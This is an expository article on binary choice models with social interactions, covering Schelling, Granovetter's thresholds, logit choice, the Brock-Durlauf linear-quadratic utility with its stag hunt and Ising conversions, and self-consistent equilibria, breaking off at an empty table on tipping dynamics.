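# Binary choice models with social interactions: utilities that depend on neighbours' choices, the linear-quadratic form and the Brock-Durlauf framework

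## Choices between two actions when others' choices matter

Binary choice models with social interactions are mathematical models in which each person chooses one of two actions, and the payoff from an action depends on what other people choose. They belong to economics, game theory and sociology. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists many applications, including fertility, recycling, the late payment of wages in Russia and the timing of commercial breaks on radio.

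Some of the best-known examples come from the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury from a stick, *Newsweek* reported why other players still went without helmets. Some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish to go without, but did so "because the other guys don't", and thought that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. A helmet protects the skull equally well whatever the other players do, but its drawbacks depend on their choices, since a lone wearer faces ridicule and a supposed handicap that disappear when everyone wears one.

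With smallpox vaccination, the payoff moves in the opposite direction. By the early 1970s the disease had almost disappeared from the United States, while complications from the vaccine killed six to eight Americans a year, according to a magazine report that Schelling cited. As more people are vaccinated, an unvaccinated person faces a smaller risk of infection and has less reason to accept the side effects. Schelling asked readers to imagine a Public Health Service announcement that the best vaccination rate for the country was two-thirds, and that at this rate a person was better off unvaccinated. Parents who believed it would want the country to reach two-thirds but would prefer that other people's children get the vaccine.

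A person's reference group is the set of people whose choices affect that person's payoff, which may be a hockey league, a school class or the families on a street. Schelling mostly assumed that only the number of people choosing each action matters, and that everyone counts equally. He gave one example where position matters too. Suppose everyone needs 100 watts to read by, everyone has a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half one's own. In a circle, each person gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts as long as all the lights are on. In a line, the people at the two ends have only one neighbour each and get 90 watts, so they switch off. The people next to them then have too little light and switch off too, and this continues until every light is off.

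Economists call the effect of one person's choice on another's payoff an externality. An externality need not change anyone's behaviour. A commuter may drive to work whatever others do and still prefer that they keep off the road. Behaviour depends on the gap between the payoffs of the two actions. When the gain from an action rises as more others take it, the action shows strategic complementarity, and when the gain falls, strategic substitutability. Helmets are complements in this sense, and so are weapons if a person would rather be armed when everyone else is and unarmed when the rest are. Vaccination is a case of substitutes. So is carrying a tow cable, because two cars with a breakdown between them need only one. (Schelling himself used "complementarity" for something else, namely situations in which everyone gains if the population divides itself between the two actions.)

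He drew each case as a pair of curves. The horizontal axis gives the number of others who choose Right, and the curves give the payoffs from Right and from Left. A person picks the action with the higher curve. If the curve for Right starts below the other and later crosses it, Right is the better choice only once enough others have chosen it. If the curves never cross, one action is best whatever others do, however much their choices affect a person's welfare. The many-person prisoner's dilemma has curves of this sort, and everyone who follows their own best action ends up worse off than if all had done the opposite.

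In other cases, the benefit of acting rises and then falls as more people act. Spraying insecticide on one plot is a waste if no neighbour sprays, worthwhile if a moderate number do, and unnecessary once nearly everyone does. Schelling saw committee meetings the same way, since attending is pointless without a quorum and unnecessary when many others attend.

### Influence through utility, prices and information

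People can affect one another's choices by changing constraints, expectations or preferences (Manski 2000, *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*), and these models deal with effects on preferences. Buyers who bid up a price constrain what other buyers can afford. Someone who learns from other people's actions and their results changes their own expectations. Preferences are affected when other people's actions alter how someone ranks the available options, and one of Manski's examples is choosing which side of the road to drive on. "Preference" is a broad term here, since a driver who keeps to the right because everyone else does may have no taste for conformity.

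In the models that follow, a person's utility depends directly on other people's choices. Steven Durlauf's *A Framework for the Study of Individual Behavior and Social Interactions* contrasts this with markets, where other people's decisions affect a buyer's choice only through prices.

Information is harder to separate from direct influence, because both can produce the same behaviour. A hockey player might go without a helmet because he takes other players' bare heads as evidence that helmets hamper play. Convincing proof that they do not would remove that reason, but not the fear of ridicule. The line between constraints and preferences is also partly a matter of convention. Manski counts congestion as an effect on constraints, but Schelling could treat a choice between two crowded highways as a binary choice by counting lost time as a lower payoff.

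### People who differ: Granovetter's thresholds

Schelling's basic diagrams give everyone the same payoffs. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter focused on differences between people, with riots as his main example. The risk of arrest falls as a crowd of rioters grows, so joining in involves strategic complementarity, but people vary in how much safety they require. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join before joining too, which is the point where the benefits begin to exceed the costs. He adapted the idea from Schelling's work on residential segregation, where the thresholds concerned leaving a neighbourhood.

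In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody else joins because nobody has a threshold of 1. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from collective outcomes.

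In symbols, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at a share r for which r = F(r). At that point the number of people already rioting is exactly the number willing to riot given that many rioters.

The result in the second crowd depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective outcome less sensitive to such small changes in the group, and so more predictable. In the riot, for example, one person with threshold 2 who joins slightly early closes the gap, and the chain continues.

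### Random utility and the logit rule

Economists usually represent this kind of randomness with a random utility model. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, trace the approach to Block and Marschak in 1960. Its best-known statistical version is Daniel McFadden's logit model, set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Each person takes the action with the higher utility, but a researcher can observe only some of what utility depends on. A random term, the preference shock, represents the rest. Blume and Durlauf also allow a second reading, in which the random term represents limited rationality.

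Write ω for an agent's choice and code the two actions as −1 and +1. Leave other people out for the moment. Let h be half the difference in utility between +1 and −1 before the shocks, so that the private utility of an action is hω: h for +1 and −h for −1. Each action also has its own shock, ε(+1) or ε(−1). The agent chooses +1 when

h + ε(+1) > −h + ε(−1),

or, after rearrangement, when the difference between the shocks, ε(−1) − ε(+1), is smaller than 2h. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the shocks. The logit model assumes that their difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, for which the probability of a value below z is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)). Putting 2h in place of z gives the logit rule:

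Prob(ω = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2βh)).

Equivalently, the log odds of choosing +1 equal β times the difference in utility, where β measures the precision of the shocks. When β is zero, the shocks alone determine the choice, and each action has probability one half. When β is very large, the agent almost always takes the action with the higher private utility.

If β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, which gives +1 a slight private advantage, the difference in utility is 0.1 and the log-odds are 0.15. The probability of choosing +1 is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.15)), or about 0.537, so about 54% of a large population of such people would choose +1. The mean choice m is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which equals tanh(βh), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. For β = 1.5, m is about 0.075. With the same h and a β of 15, about 82% would choose +1. People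 in this example ignore one another's choices, so it serves as a baseline for measuring the effect of social influence.

### How the strands came together

Social scientists had studied self-fulfilling expectations well before Schelling. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* cites Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of voters who like to back the winner, or the underdog. Simon asked whether a published election forecast could be correct if it changed votes. It could, although more than one forecast might prove correct once voters believed it.

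The mathematics for large populations whose members' choices depend on one another came from statistical physics. A random field describes many random variables at once by specifying how each depends on the others. Physicists use random fields to model magnets, in which each atom responds to the orientation of its neighbours. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit Hans Föllmer with being the first to use them in economic modelling, in 1974. Föllmer modelled an exchange economy whose consumers influence one another's preferences. Lawrence Blume applied the approach to game theory in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), which studies large populations of players who each interact directly with a few neighbours and revise their choices at random moments.

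The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf then added social influence to McFadden's kind of choice model. Their first version, *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, dates from October 1995. The published article, *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001), became the standard reference for the field.

### Private, social and random utility

Brock and Durlauf divide the utility that agent i gets from an action into three parts:

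V(ω) = u(ω) + S(ω, m) + ε(ω).

Private utility, u(ω), is what the agent would gain or lose from an action regardless of other people. With only two actions, it can always be written as hω plus a constant, which drops out because it is the same for both actions. The value of h may differ across people with income, schooling or anything else the researcher can observe. Social utility, S(ω, m), depends on the action and on m, the average choice the agent expects from the reference group. In the simplest version it is Jωm, where J measures the strength of the interaction. The last term is the preference shock.

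When choosing, an agent knows their own private utility and their own two shocks. Durlauf assumes that shocks are independent across people and that an agent has no information about anyone else's. The agent therefore cannot tell what any particular person will do and responds to the average choice they expect from others. In Granovetter's square, by contrast, people watch the crowd and react to what they see. Durlauf's model suits decisions that people make at about the same time or out of one another's sight.

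The logit rule carries over, with social utility added to the comparison:

Prob(ω = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[2h + S(+1, m) − S(−1, m)])).

The earlier agent, with β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, might expect most others to choose +1. If that expectation raises the utility difference from 0.1 to 1.1, the probability of choosing +1 rises from 54% to 84%. If the agent instead expects most others to choose −1, and the difference falls to −0.9, the probability drops to 21%. Either expectation could help bring about the expected behaviour, which is why these models can have more than one equilibrium.

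This set-up still has thresholds, but they are implicit. Under strategic complementarity, the more strongly an agent's shocks favour +1, the fewer others the agent must expect to choose +1 before choosing it too. Each draw of the shocks therefore fixes a threshold for every agent. In a large population, the logistic distribution spreads these thresholds smoothly, without a gap like the one that stopped Granovetter's second riot.

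Durlauf assumes only that people can rank the options they face and take the one they rank highest, not that they carry utility functions in their heads and calculate with them. He concedes that choice-based reasoning this general is tautological, since almost any behaviour counts as utility-maximising until someone specifies the preferences, beliefs and constraints behind it. Most of the model's predictions about social influence therefore depend on the form of the social utility term S.

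## The linear-quadratic utility and why it is used

Economists usually give the social utility term one of two forms. With proportional spillovers,

S(ω, m) = Jωm.

An agent gains if their choice has the same sign as the average they expect and loses if it has the opposite sign. The further the average is from zero, the more is at stake. With a conformity effect,

S(ω, m) = −(J/2)(ω − m)².

Here the agent incurs a penalty proportional to the square of their distance from the average. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, associates this form with Bernheim's 1994 work.

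One form contains rewards and the other only penalties, yet they lead to the same choices. Multiplying out the square gives

−(J/2)(ω² − 2ωm + m²) = Jωm − (J/2)(1 + m²),

because ω² equals 1 whether ω is −1 or +1. The conformity effect is therefore the proportional spillover minus (J/2)(1 + m²). The subtracted amount depends on what the agent expects of others, but the agent's own choice has no effect on it. It lowers the utility of both actions equally and drops out of the comparison.

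Suppose that J = 1 and that an agent expects three-quarters of the group to choose +1, so that m = 0.5. Under proportional spillovers, the social utility is 0.5 for +1 and −0.5 for −1. Under the conformity effect, it is −0.125 for +1 and −1.125 for −1. The difference between the two actions is 1 in both cases, which is the amount that raised the earlier agent's probability of choosing +1 from 54% to 84%. The agent is 0.625 worse off under the conformity effect whichever action they take, which matters for welfare but is something researchers cannot infer from choices alone.

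There are variants of the penalty. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, use the expected squared distance from the average that the others actually produce, where the formula above uses the squared distance from the expected average. The two differ by J/2 times the variance of the others' average, which the agent cannot influence either. A draft by Blume and Durlauf has a separate penalty for disagreeing with each other person, based on (ω_i − ω_j)², where i is the agent and j the other person. Both choices now have a square of 1, so

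−(J_ij/2)(ω_i − ω_j)² = J_ij ω_i ω_j − J_ij.

This equals zero if the two people agree and −2J_ij if they disagree. It differs from a proportional spillover from one person to the other only by a constant.

All these utilities are linear-quadratic, meaning that they contain no terms above second order in the agents' actions. The square of each action is a constant, which leaves only linear terms such as hω_i and products such as J_ij ω_i ω_j. If people instead chose a continuous quantity, such as hours of study, ω² would vary with the choice and the two forms would produce different behaviour.

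### Payoffs between two people

For two people with two actions each, the linear-quadratic form involves no approximation. Let agent i's payoff be a if both choose +1, b if only i does, c if only the other person does, and d if neither does. The expression (1 + ω)/2 equals 1 when ω is +1 and 0 when ω is −1, while (1 − ω)/2 does the reverse. Agent i's payoff is therefore

[a(1 + ω_i)(1 + ω_j) + b(1 + ω_i)(1 − ω_j) + c(1 − ω_i)(1 + ω_j) + d(1 − ω_i)(1 − ω_j)]/4.

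For any pair of choices, three of the four products are zero and the remaining one equals 4, so the expression gives the right payoff. Multiplying out the brackets produces constants, multiples of ω_i, multiples of ω_j and multiples of ω_iω_j, and nothing else. Every possible payoff table therefore fits

k + hω_i + gω_j + Jω_iω_j,

with

k = (a + b + c + d)/4,
h = (a + b − c − d)/4,
g = (a − b + c − d)/4,
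J = (a − b − c + d)/4.

The constant k is the average payoff. The coefficient h is half the gain from choosing +1, averaged over the other person's two possible choices. The level term gω_j is the effect of the other person's choice on agent i's welfare, averaged over i's own two choices. The gain from choosing +1 rises by 4J when the other person switches from −1 to +1. Only h and J affect what agent i does, because k and gω_j are the same whichever option i chooses.

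The h and J terms come from the Ising model, the standard physics model of a magnet, in which h is an external magnetic field and J is the coupling between neighbouring atoms. *Asymmetric games on networks* (2024) gives the same conversion, including the division by four. Galam and Walliser (2009), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, print different divisors in their final formulas, but their earlier definitions also imply division by four for both h and J.

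### The stag hunt and the missing level term

In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 2 for hunting hare, whatever the partner does. With stag as +1, a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 2. The formulas give k = 1.75, h = −0.25, g = 0.75 and J = 0.75.

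The positive J reflects complementarity, since hunting stag has a higher payoff when the partner does too. The negative h means that hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either, because hare yields 2 and stag yields an expected 1.5. Game theorists call such an action risk-dominant. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) draws the same parallel in general terms, where the coupling corresponds to a coordination game and the field to risk dominance. The hunter prefers stag when h + Jm is positive, which requires m to be above one-third. This is equivalent to the partner hunting stag with a probability above two-thirds.

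Blume and Durlauf have remarked that their utility function excludes the stag hunt. The conversion seems to contradict this, as does their own draft, where they state that the payoffs of every two-person game fit the function once one strategy is labelled +1 and the other −1. However, their function has no term corresponding to gω_j. The table compares the original payoffs with those that remain after removing both k and gω_j.

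| Agent's choice | Partner's choice | Stag hunt payoff | hω_i + Jω_iω_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 0.5 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Stag | 2 | −0.5 |
| Hare | Hare | 2 | 1 |

In both versions of the game, hunting stag is better than hunting hare by 1 if the partner hunts stag, and worse by 2 if the partner hunts hare. The hunters therefore behave identically in the two games, whatever they believe about each other. But both prefer hunting stag together in the original game and hunting hare together in the reduced game. Without the level term, as in Blume and Durlauf's form, each hunter gets J + h if both choose +1 and J − h if both choose −1, so the risk-dominant action is also the better one for everyone. In a stag hunt, the risk-dominant action has to be the worse one. Blume and Durlauf are therefore right about the stag hunt as a problem of welfare, although their form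 describes the hunters' behaviour exactly.

Galam and Walliser reach the same conclusion for all games with two players and two actions. They sort the games by the players' best responses into 15 configurations, including games with ties and games with no pure-strategy equilibrium. Giving each player their own h and J is enough to reproduce every configuration. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so the first player needs a positive J and the second a negative J. But h and J cannot reproduce every pattern of Pareto comparisons, which show whether one outcome is better for everyone than another. Galam and Walliser therefore add a term that is linear in the other player's action, the level term gω_j, and note that it had no physical meaning in the Ising model.

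The prisoner's dilemma is a more extreme case. Suppose that joint cooperation gives each player 3, joint defection gives each 1, and one-sided defection gives 4 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. Coding cooperation as +1 and defection as −1 gives h = −0.5, J = 0 and g = 1.5. Each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so the other's choice has no influence on behaviour, although it matters a good deal to each player's payoff. If g were zero, each player would still prefer to defect, but there would be no dilemma because neither would be hurt by the other's defection.

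The level term also separates the stag hunt from related games. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* defines a coordination dilemma as a situation in which everyone wants to match the others but also benefits, whatever they choose, when more people adopt the better option. The classic stag hunt is a boundary case, because a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does. In the notation used here, a partner's switch to +1 changes the payoff of someone choosing −1 by 2(g − J). This change is zero in the stag hunt, where g = J, and positive in a coordination dilemma. If g is zero and J is positive, as in Blume and Durlauf's form, people who choose −1 are worse off when someone else switches to +1.

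A hunt with more than two people can depart from the form in behaviour as well as in welfare. If hunters from a large population meet in pairs and play the two-person game, nothing changes, since each still faces a sum or an average of pairwise payoffs. Now let the stag require three hunters, with 3 for each if all take part and 0 for anyone who goes after it with too few companions. The gain from choosing stag over hare is

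3(1 + ω_j)(1 + ω_k)/4 − 2,

where j and k are the other two hunters. Multiplying out produces the product ω_jω_k, so the utility of hunter i contains a term in ω_iω_jω_k, with a coefficient of 0.375. It measures something that no set of pairwise terms can express, namely that one companion is useless without the other. With no companions or one, hunting stag costs 2 compared with hare, and with two it gains 1. A linear-quadratic utility that gave the first two figures correctly would have to give −2 for the third as well. *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025) describes a game-based model with exactly this kind of addition, a three-body term that appears when there are three agents.

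### Why economists use the form

Many situations do consist of pairwise encounters, and for these the form is exact. Adding up an agent's payoffs from several two-person games gives

h_iω_i + Σ_j J_ijω_iω_j

plus terms outside the agent's control. There may be a different J_ij for each partner, and h_i collects the private terms from all the games. A standard story in game theory has the members of a large population meet at random in pairs. The average payoff against a randomly drawn opponent is then hω + Jω times the average choice of the others, as Blume and Durlauf note, and this is the utility with proportional spillovers.

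The hunter's h of −0.25 comes entirely from the risk of hunting with an unreliable partner, not from a taste for hare. In *Asymmetric games on networks*, the private term h also grows in size with the number of neighbours, because the payoffs from the games with each neighbour are added up. A hunter with two neighbours has an h of −0.5 and one with ten has an h of −2.5, although both face the same payoff table. Blume and Durlauf avoid a similar dependence on population size by dividing J equally among the other members of the population, so the balance between private and social utility stays the same as the population grows.

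The form also means that an agent needs to predict only the mean choice of each other person, not how their choices vary together. Since the agent controls ω_i, the expected value of J_ijω_iω_j is J_ijω_i times the expected value of ω_j. In the three-person hunt, the means are not enough. Suppose that each companion hunts stag with probability 0.7. If they decide independently, both hunt stag with probability 0.49, and hunting stag yields an expected 1.47, less than the 2 from hare. If they always act together, both hunt stag with probability 0.7, and hunting stag yields an expected 2.1. The best action differs between the two cases, although each companion's mean choice is 0.4 in both.

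Under Durlauf's assumption of independent shocks, an agent could multiply the two probabilities without knowing anything about correlation. The linear-quadratic simplification is more useful when people share a source of uncertainty, such as the weather on the day of the hunt. It also helps in small groups, where the actual average may be far from its expected value, because this spread doesn't affect the agent's choice under a linear-quadratic utility.

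The linear-quadratic form also measures social influence with a single number, J. For each unit increase in the expected average choice, the utility difference between +1 and −1 changes by 2J, and the log odds of choosing +1 change by 2βJ. Choices are complements if J is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Researchers can let J vary between pairs of people without changing the structure, as Volpe does by giving each type of person a separate coefficient for each type of peer. However, the numbers are harder to interpret because different situations can share them. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* points out that several games correspond to one Ising model, as with the stag hunt and its reduced version in the table.

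Finally, if influence is symmetric, so that J_ij = J_ji for every pair, a single function of everyone's choices can replace the separate utilities. Whenever one person switches, this function changes by exactly as much as that person's own utility, which makes long-run behaviour much easier to calculate. *Asymmetric games on networks* shows that, in its set-up, symmetry requires J to be the same for all players, though their private incentives may differ. Symmetry follows in physics from the equality of action and reaction, but influence between people need not be symmetric, since an older pupil may influence a younger one without being influenced in return.

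### Constant influence and its costs

None of these conveniences is evidence that social influence really is linear. With two actions, the agent's own choice is never the problem, because any social utility at all fits

S(ω, m) = ωs(m) + a level term,

where s(m) is half the difference between S(+1, m) and S(−1, m). The restriction lies in making s(m) the straight line Jm. Each additional person who chooses +1 then adds the same amount to everyone else's incentive, whether that person is the first to do so or the last.

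The restriction applies to utility, so probabilities can still respond unevenly to changes in m. With β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, raising m from 0 to 0.1 moves the probability of choosing +1 from about 54% to 61%. Raising m from 0.8 to 0.9 changes utility by the same amount but moves the probability only from about 93% to 95%, because most people already clearly prefer +1 and few are close to indifferent.

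Thresholds of the kind that Granovetter described also survive. What the straight line rules out is a threshold in the incentive itself, such as a quorum. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* describes a many-person stag hunt, taken from Pacheco and colleagues, in which a public good appears only if at least L people contribute. A contributor always pays a cost K. Once the good exists, each member of the group receives the value V multiplied by the share of the group who contributed. One case in the paper has L = 5, V = 2.5 and K = 4/3. Applied to a group of six, these figures imply the following gains from contributing:

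| Other contributors | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −1.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −0.92 |

Contributing is worthwhile only for the person who completes the quorum. With fewer contributors the effort is wasted, and with more the good is provided anyway. The incentive to contribute is therefore negative, then positive, then negative again as the number of other contributors rises. A straight line can change sign only once, so the linear form gets the incentive wrong somewhere for any value of J. It also fails for Schelling's insecticide example, where the benefit of spraying rises and then falls as more neighbours spray. Such incentives can change the collective result. According to *Dying to cooperate*, earlier models of the many-person stag hunt in infinite populations can produce universal defection, coordination on one action, or a lasting mixture of contributors and non-contributors.

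Averaging also means that a person whose two friends will adopt a new product with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 responds exactly as if both probabilities were 0.5. But a single enthusiastic friend might matter more than the average suggests, or a single reluctant one might hold the person back. *When the Norm is Wrong* (2026) reports that the vast majority of empirical studies use a linear norm, which is the mean or the total of peers' behaviour. The paper develops a more flexible alternative for binary choices, in which an additional parameter determines whether the norm lies near the average or near the most extreme peers, and applies it to the adoption of microfinance. It also cites 2026 work by Boucher and Bramoullé that derives linear interactions in binary choices from underlying behaviour. A linear norm can therefore have a theoretical basis, but whether it suits a particular setting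 is an empirical question.

### When the two actions carry different social weights

Proportional spillovers and conformity are no longer equivalent if J depends on the agent's own choice. Brock and Durlauf allow for this with two strengths, J₊ for someone who chooses +1 and J₋ for someone who chooses −1. For instance, a hockey player might mind standing out for wearing a helmet more than standing out for not wearing one.

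With proportional spillovers, choosing +1 brings J₊m and choosing −1 brings −J₋m. The social part of the utility difference is

(J₊ + J₋)m.

With a conformity effect, the two penalties are (J₊/2)(1 − m)² and (J₋/2)(1 + m)². Subtracting them gives

(J₊ + J₋)m + [(J₋ − J₊)/2](1 + m²).

The additional term cancelled when J was the same for both actions. It now favours the action with the smaller penalty.

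Let +1 stand for wearing a helmet, with J₊ = 1.5, J₋ = 1 and the usual h = 0.05, and suppose a player expects the league to split evenly, so that m = 0. Proportional spillovers then have no effect, because an average of zero adds nothing to the utility of either action. The utility difference is just the private difference of 0.1, and with β = 1.5 about 54% of such players wear a helmet. Under the conformity effect, both actions lie at a distance of 1 from the average, but this distance lowers utility by 0.75 with a helmet and by 0.5 without. The utility difference falls to −0.15, and only about 44% wear one.

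Redefining h can absorb the constant part of the additional term, (J₋ − J₊)/2, as a private preference against helmets, but it cannot absorb the part that contains m², which changes with the group's behaviour, so the mismatch remains. In the helmet example, the utility difference rises by 2.5 per unit of m under proportional spillovers, whatever the value of m. Under the conformity effect it rises at a rate of 2.5 − 0.5m, so a further increase in m adds less to the appeal of helmets when they are already common. A researcher who suspects that social pressure differs between the two actions therefore has to decide which form is right, and can in principle use observed behaviour to do so.

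### Choices coded 0 and 1

Many economists, Volpe among them, code the two actions as 0 and 1, which changes the meaning of both h and J. Let x be the share of people choosing +1, so that m = 2x − 1. The log odds of choosing +1 are

2β(h + Jm) = 2β(h − J) + 4βJx.

A model with 0/1 choices and logistic shocks of unit precision writes the same log odds as h′ + J′x. The conversion is therefore

h′ = 2β(h − J) and J′ = 4βJ.

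For β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, the new values are h′ = −2.85 and J′ = 6. Here h′ measures the incentive to choose +1 when nobody else does, while h measures half the incentive when the group is evenly divided. So h′ is negative even though the agent slightly prefers that choice, and a reader who missed the change of coding might mistake it for a strong private dislike of +1.

The stag hunt is easier to read in this coding. The gain from hunting stag is 3x − 2, where x is the probability that the partner also hunts stag. A lone stag hunter gives up 2, and a partner who is certain to hunt stag adds 3 to the gain. Before any scaling by β, the constant −2 is 2(h − J) and the slope 3 is 4J, with h = −0.25 and J = 0.75.

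The conformity effect needs an adjustment too. When ω is 0 or 1, ω² equals ω and no longer equals 1, so that

−(J′/2)(ω − x)² = J′ωx − (J′/2)ω − (J′/2)x².

The middle term depends on the agent's choice. Volpe notes that the quadratic penalty leads agents to make the same choices as the proportional form, but with 0/1 coding this holds only if h′ is larger by J′/2 in the penalty version. Switching between the forms without adjusting h′ would change the predicted behaviour.

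The coding of choices also changes how large the social-interaction coefficient must be. Brock and Durlauf show that several self-consistent averages can exist only when social interactions exceed a threshold. A small rise in the share of people expected to choose +1 must, at some point, produce a larger rise in the share who actually choose it. In the 0/1 model, the ratio of the actual rise to the expected rise is J′ times the density of the shocks, which roughly measures how many people are close to indifferent. The logistic density with unit precision peaks at 1/4, so J′ must exceed 4. With choices coded −1 and +1 and β = 1, the same condition is J > 1. If the shocks follow a standard normal distribution, whose density peaks at about 0.40, the 0/1 threshold falls to about 2.5. Even above the threshold, a strong private preference for one action can leave only one equilibrium.

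## The Brock-Durlauf equilibrium

In the simplest version of their model, Brock and Durlauf make four assumptions. Everyone has the same private utility h. Each person gives every other person the same weight, which is J/(I − 1) in a population of I people. The preference shocks are independent across people and follow the logistic rule with the same β. Finally, people's expectations are correct, meaning that the average choice they expect is the average their choices produce.

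### Deriving the equation

Suppose that everyone expects each other person's choice to average m. Adding up the weighted terms for the I − 1 others gives a social utility of Jmω, so the whole of utility apart from the shock is (h + Jm)ω. The two actions differ by 2(h + Jm). Writing x for β(h + Jm), the logit rule becomes

Prob(ω = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + exp(−x)),

and the probability of −1 is the same expression with exp(−x) on top. The mean choice is the first probability minus the second:

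(exp(x) − exp(−x))/(exp(x) + exp(−x)) = tanh(x).

This is the mean that results when people expect m. Correct expectations require the two to be equal, which gives

m = tanh(β(h + Jm)).

A solution to the equation is a self-consistent equilibrium. The same equation appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom interacts equally with every other.

Most expectations about the mean choice turn out to be wrong when people act on them. With β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, people who expect an even split (m = 0) produce a mean of 0.075. If they expect 0.075, the mean is 0.185.

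The derivation supposed that everyone has the same mean choice. When J is positive, nothing else is possible. Let M be the sum of everyone's means. A person with mean μ then satisfies

μ = tanh(β(h + J(M − μ)/(I − 1))).

As μ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so only one μ satisfies the equation for a given M, and everyone has that same μ. Blume and Durlauf state this result without giving the argument, and show that the result can fail when people respond only to their neighbours.

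At least one equilibrium always exists. The response curve, tanh(β(h + Jm)), gives the actual mean for each expected mean m. It is continuous and lies strictly between −1 and +1, so it is above m at m = −1 and below m at m = +1. It must therefore equal m somewhere in between.

The equation gives the expected average choice, and in a large population the actual average is close to it. Once everyone holds the same expectation, each person's choice depends only on their own shock, so the choices are independent and the law of large numbers applies. Each choice has variance 1 − m², and among I people the share choosing +1 has a standard deviation of half the square root of (1 − m²)/I. At a mean of 0.886, where about 94% choose +1, the standard deviation is 2.3 percentage points among 100 people and 0.23 points among 10,000.

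### One solution or three

It is easier to count the solutions by turning the equation round and finding the private incentive that would support a given mean. Gordon, Nadal and colleagues use this method in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007), where the incentive includes the price of a good and m corresponds to the share of people who buy it. Applying the inverse function artanh to both sides gives

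βh = artanh(m) − βJm.

The derivative of the right side with respect to m is 1/(1 − m²) − βJ, and its first term is at least 1. If βJ is at most 1, the right side therefore rises from minus infinity to plus infinity and takes each value of βh exactly once, so there is one equilibrium. This includes every negative J, for which people want to differ from the majority and so weaken it.

If βJ is greater than 1, the right side rises, falls and then rises again. It turns where 1/(1 − m²) = βJ, which means at

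m = ±√(1 − 1/(βJ)).

At these points the response curve just touches the line where actual and expected means are equal. Putting the negative value of m into the expression for βh gives the height of the upper turning point,

√(βJ(βJ − 1)) − artanh√(1 − 1/(βJ)),

and the lower turning point is the same distance below zero. There are three equilibria when |βh| is smaller than this threshold, two when it is equal, and one when it is larger.

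For β = 1.5 and J = 1, the threshold is 0.866 − 0.658, or about 0.208. With h = 0.05, βh is only 0.075, so there are three solutions:

| Mean choice m | Share choosing +1 | Slope of the response curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.886 | 94% | 0.32 |
| −0.152 | 42% | 1.47 |
| −0.819 | 9% | 0.49 |

Only one of the three equilibria has the same sign as h. In the other two, most people choose −1 even though everyone has a slight private preference for +1 before shocks.

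The threshold for |βh| rises quickly with βJ, from 0.02 when βJ is 1.1 to 0.53 when βJ is 2. At the lower value, even a weak private preference leaves a single equilibrium. With J = 1 and h = 0.05, three equilibria appear once β exceeds about 1.21. They never appear if |h| is at least as large as J, however small the shocks, because the private incentive then outweighs the pressure to conform even when everyone else makes the opposite choice.

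As β grows, the outer equilibria approach −1 and +1. The middle one approaches −h/J, where the private and social incentives cancel, so an agent without a shock would be indifferent.

Two groups with the same h, J and β can therefore behave very differently. In one school 94% of pupils might choose +1, and in another 9%. Brock and Durlauf present the model as a possible explanation for such large gaps. There is some evidence that real social influence is strong enough to produce multiple equilibria. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (2011), Bisin, Moro and Topa fitted a model with social interactions to data on teenage smoking. At their estimated parameters, multiple equilibria were pervasive, and the selection of one equilibrium over another accounted for about 15% of observed smoking. These estimates depend on separating peer influence from everything else that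 pupils in a school share.

### Stability and the tipping point

Nothing so far explains how a population arrives at an equilibrium. A simple account has people choose repeatedly and expect the last period's average to continue:

m(t + 1) = tanh(β(h + Jm(t))).

At an equilibrium, the mean choice stays the same from one round to the next. Near an equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by the slope of the response curve, βJ(1 − m²). At the upper equilibrium the slope is 0.32, so about two-thirds of any small deviation disappears in the first round. At the lower equilibrium, about half disappears. At the middle equilibrium the slope is 1.47, so a small deviation grows by almost half each round.

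Two populations that start close together on either side of the middle equilibrium therefore end up far apart:

| Round | Share choosing +1, first population | Share choosing +1, second population |
|---|---|---|
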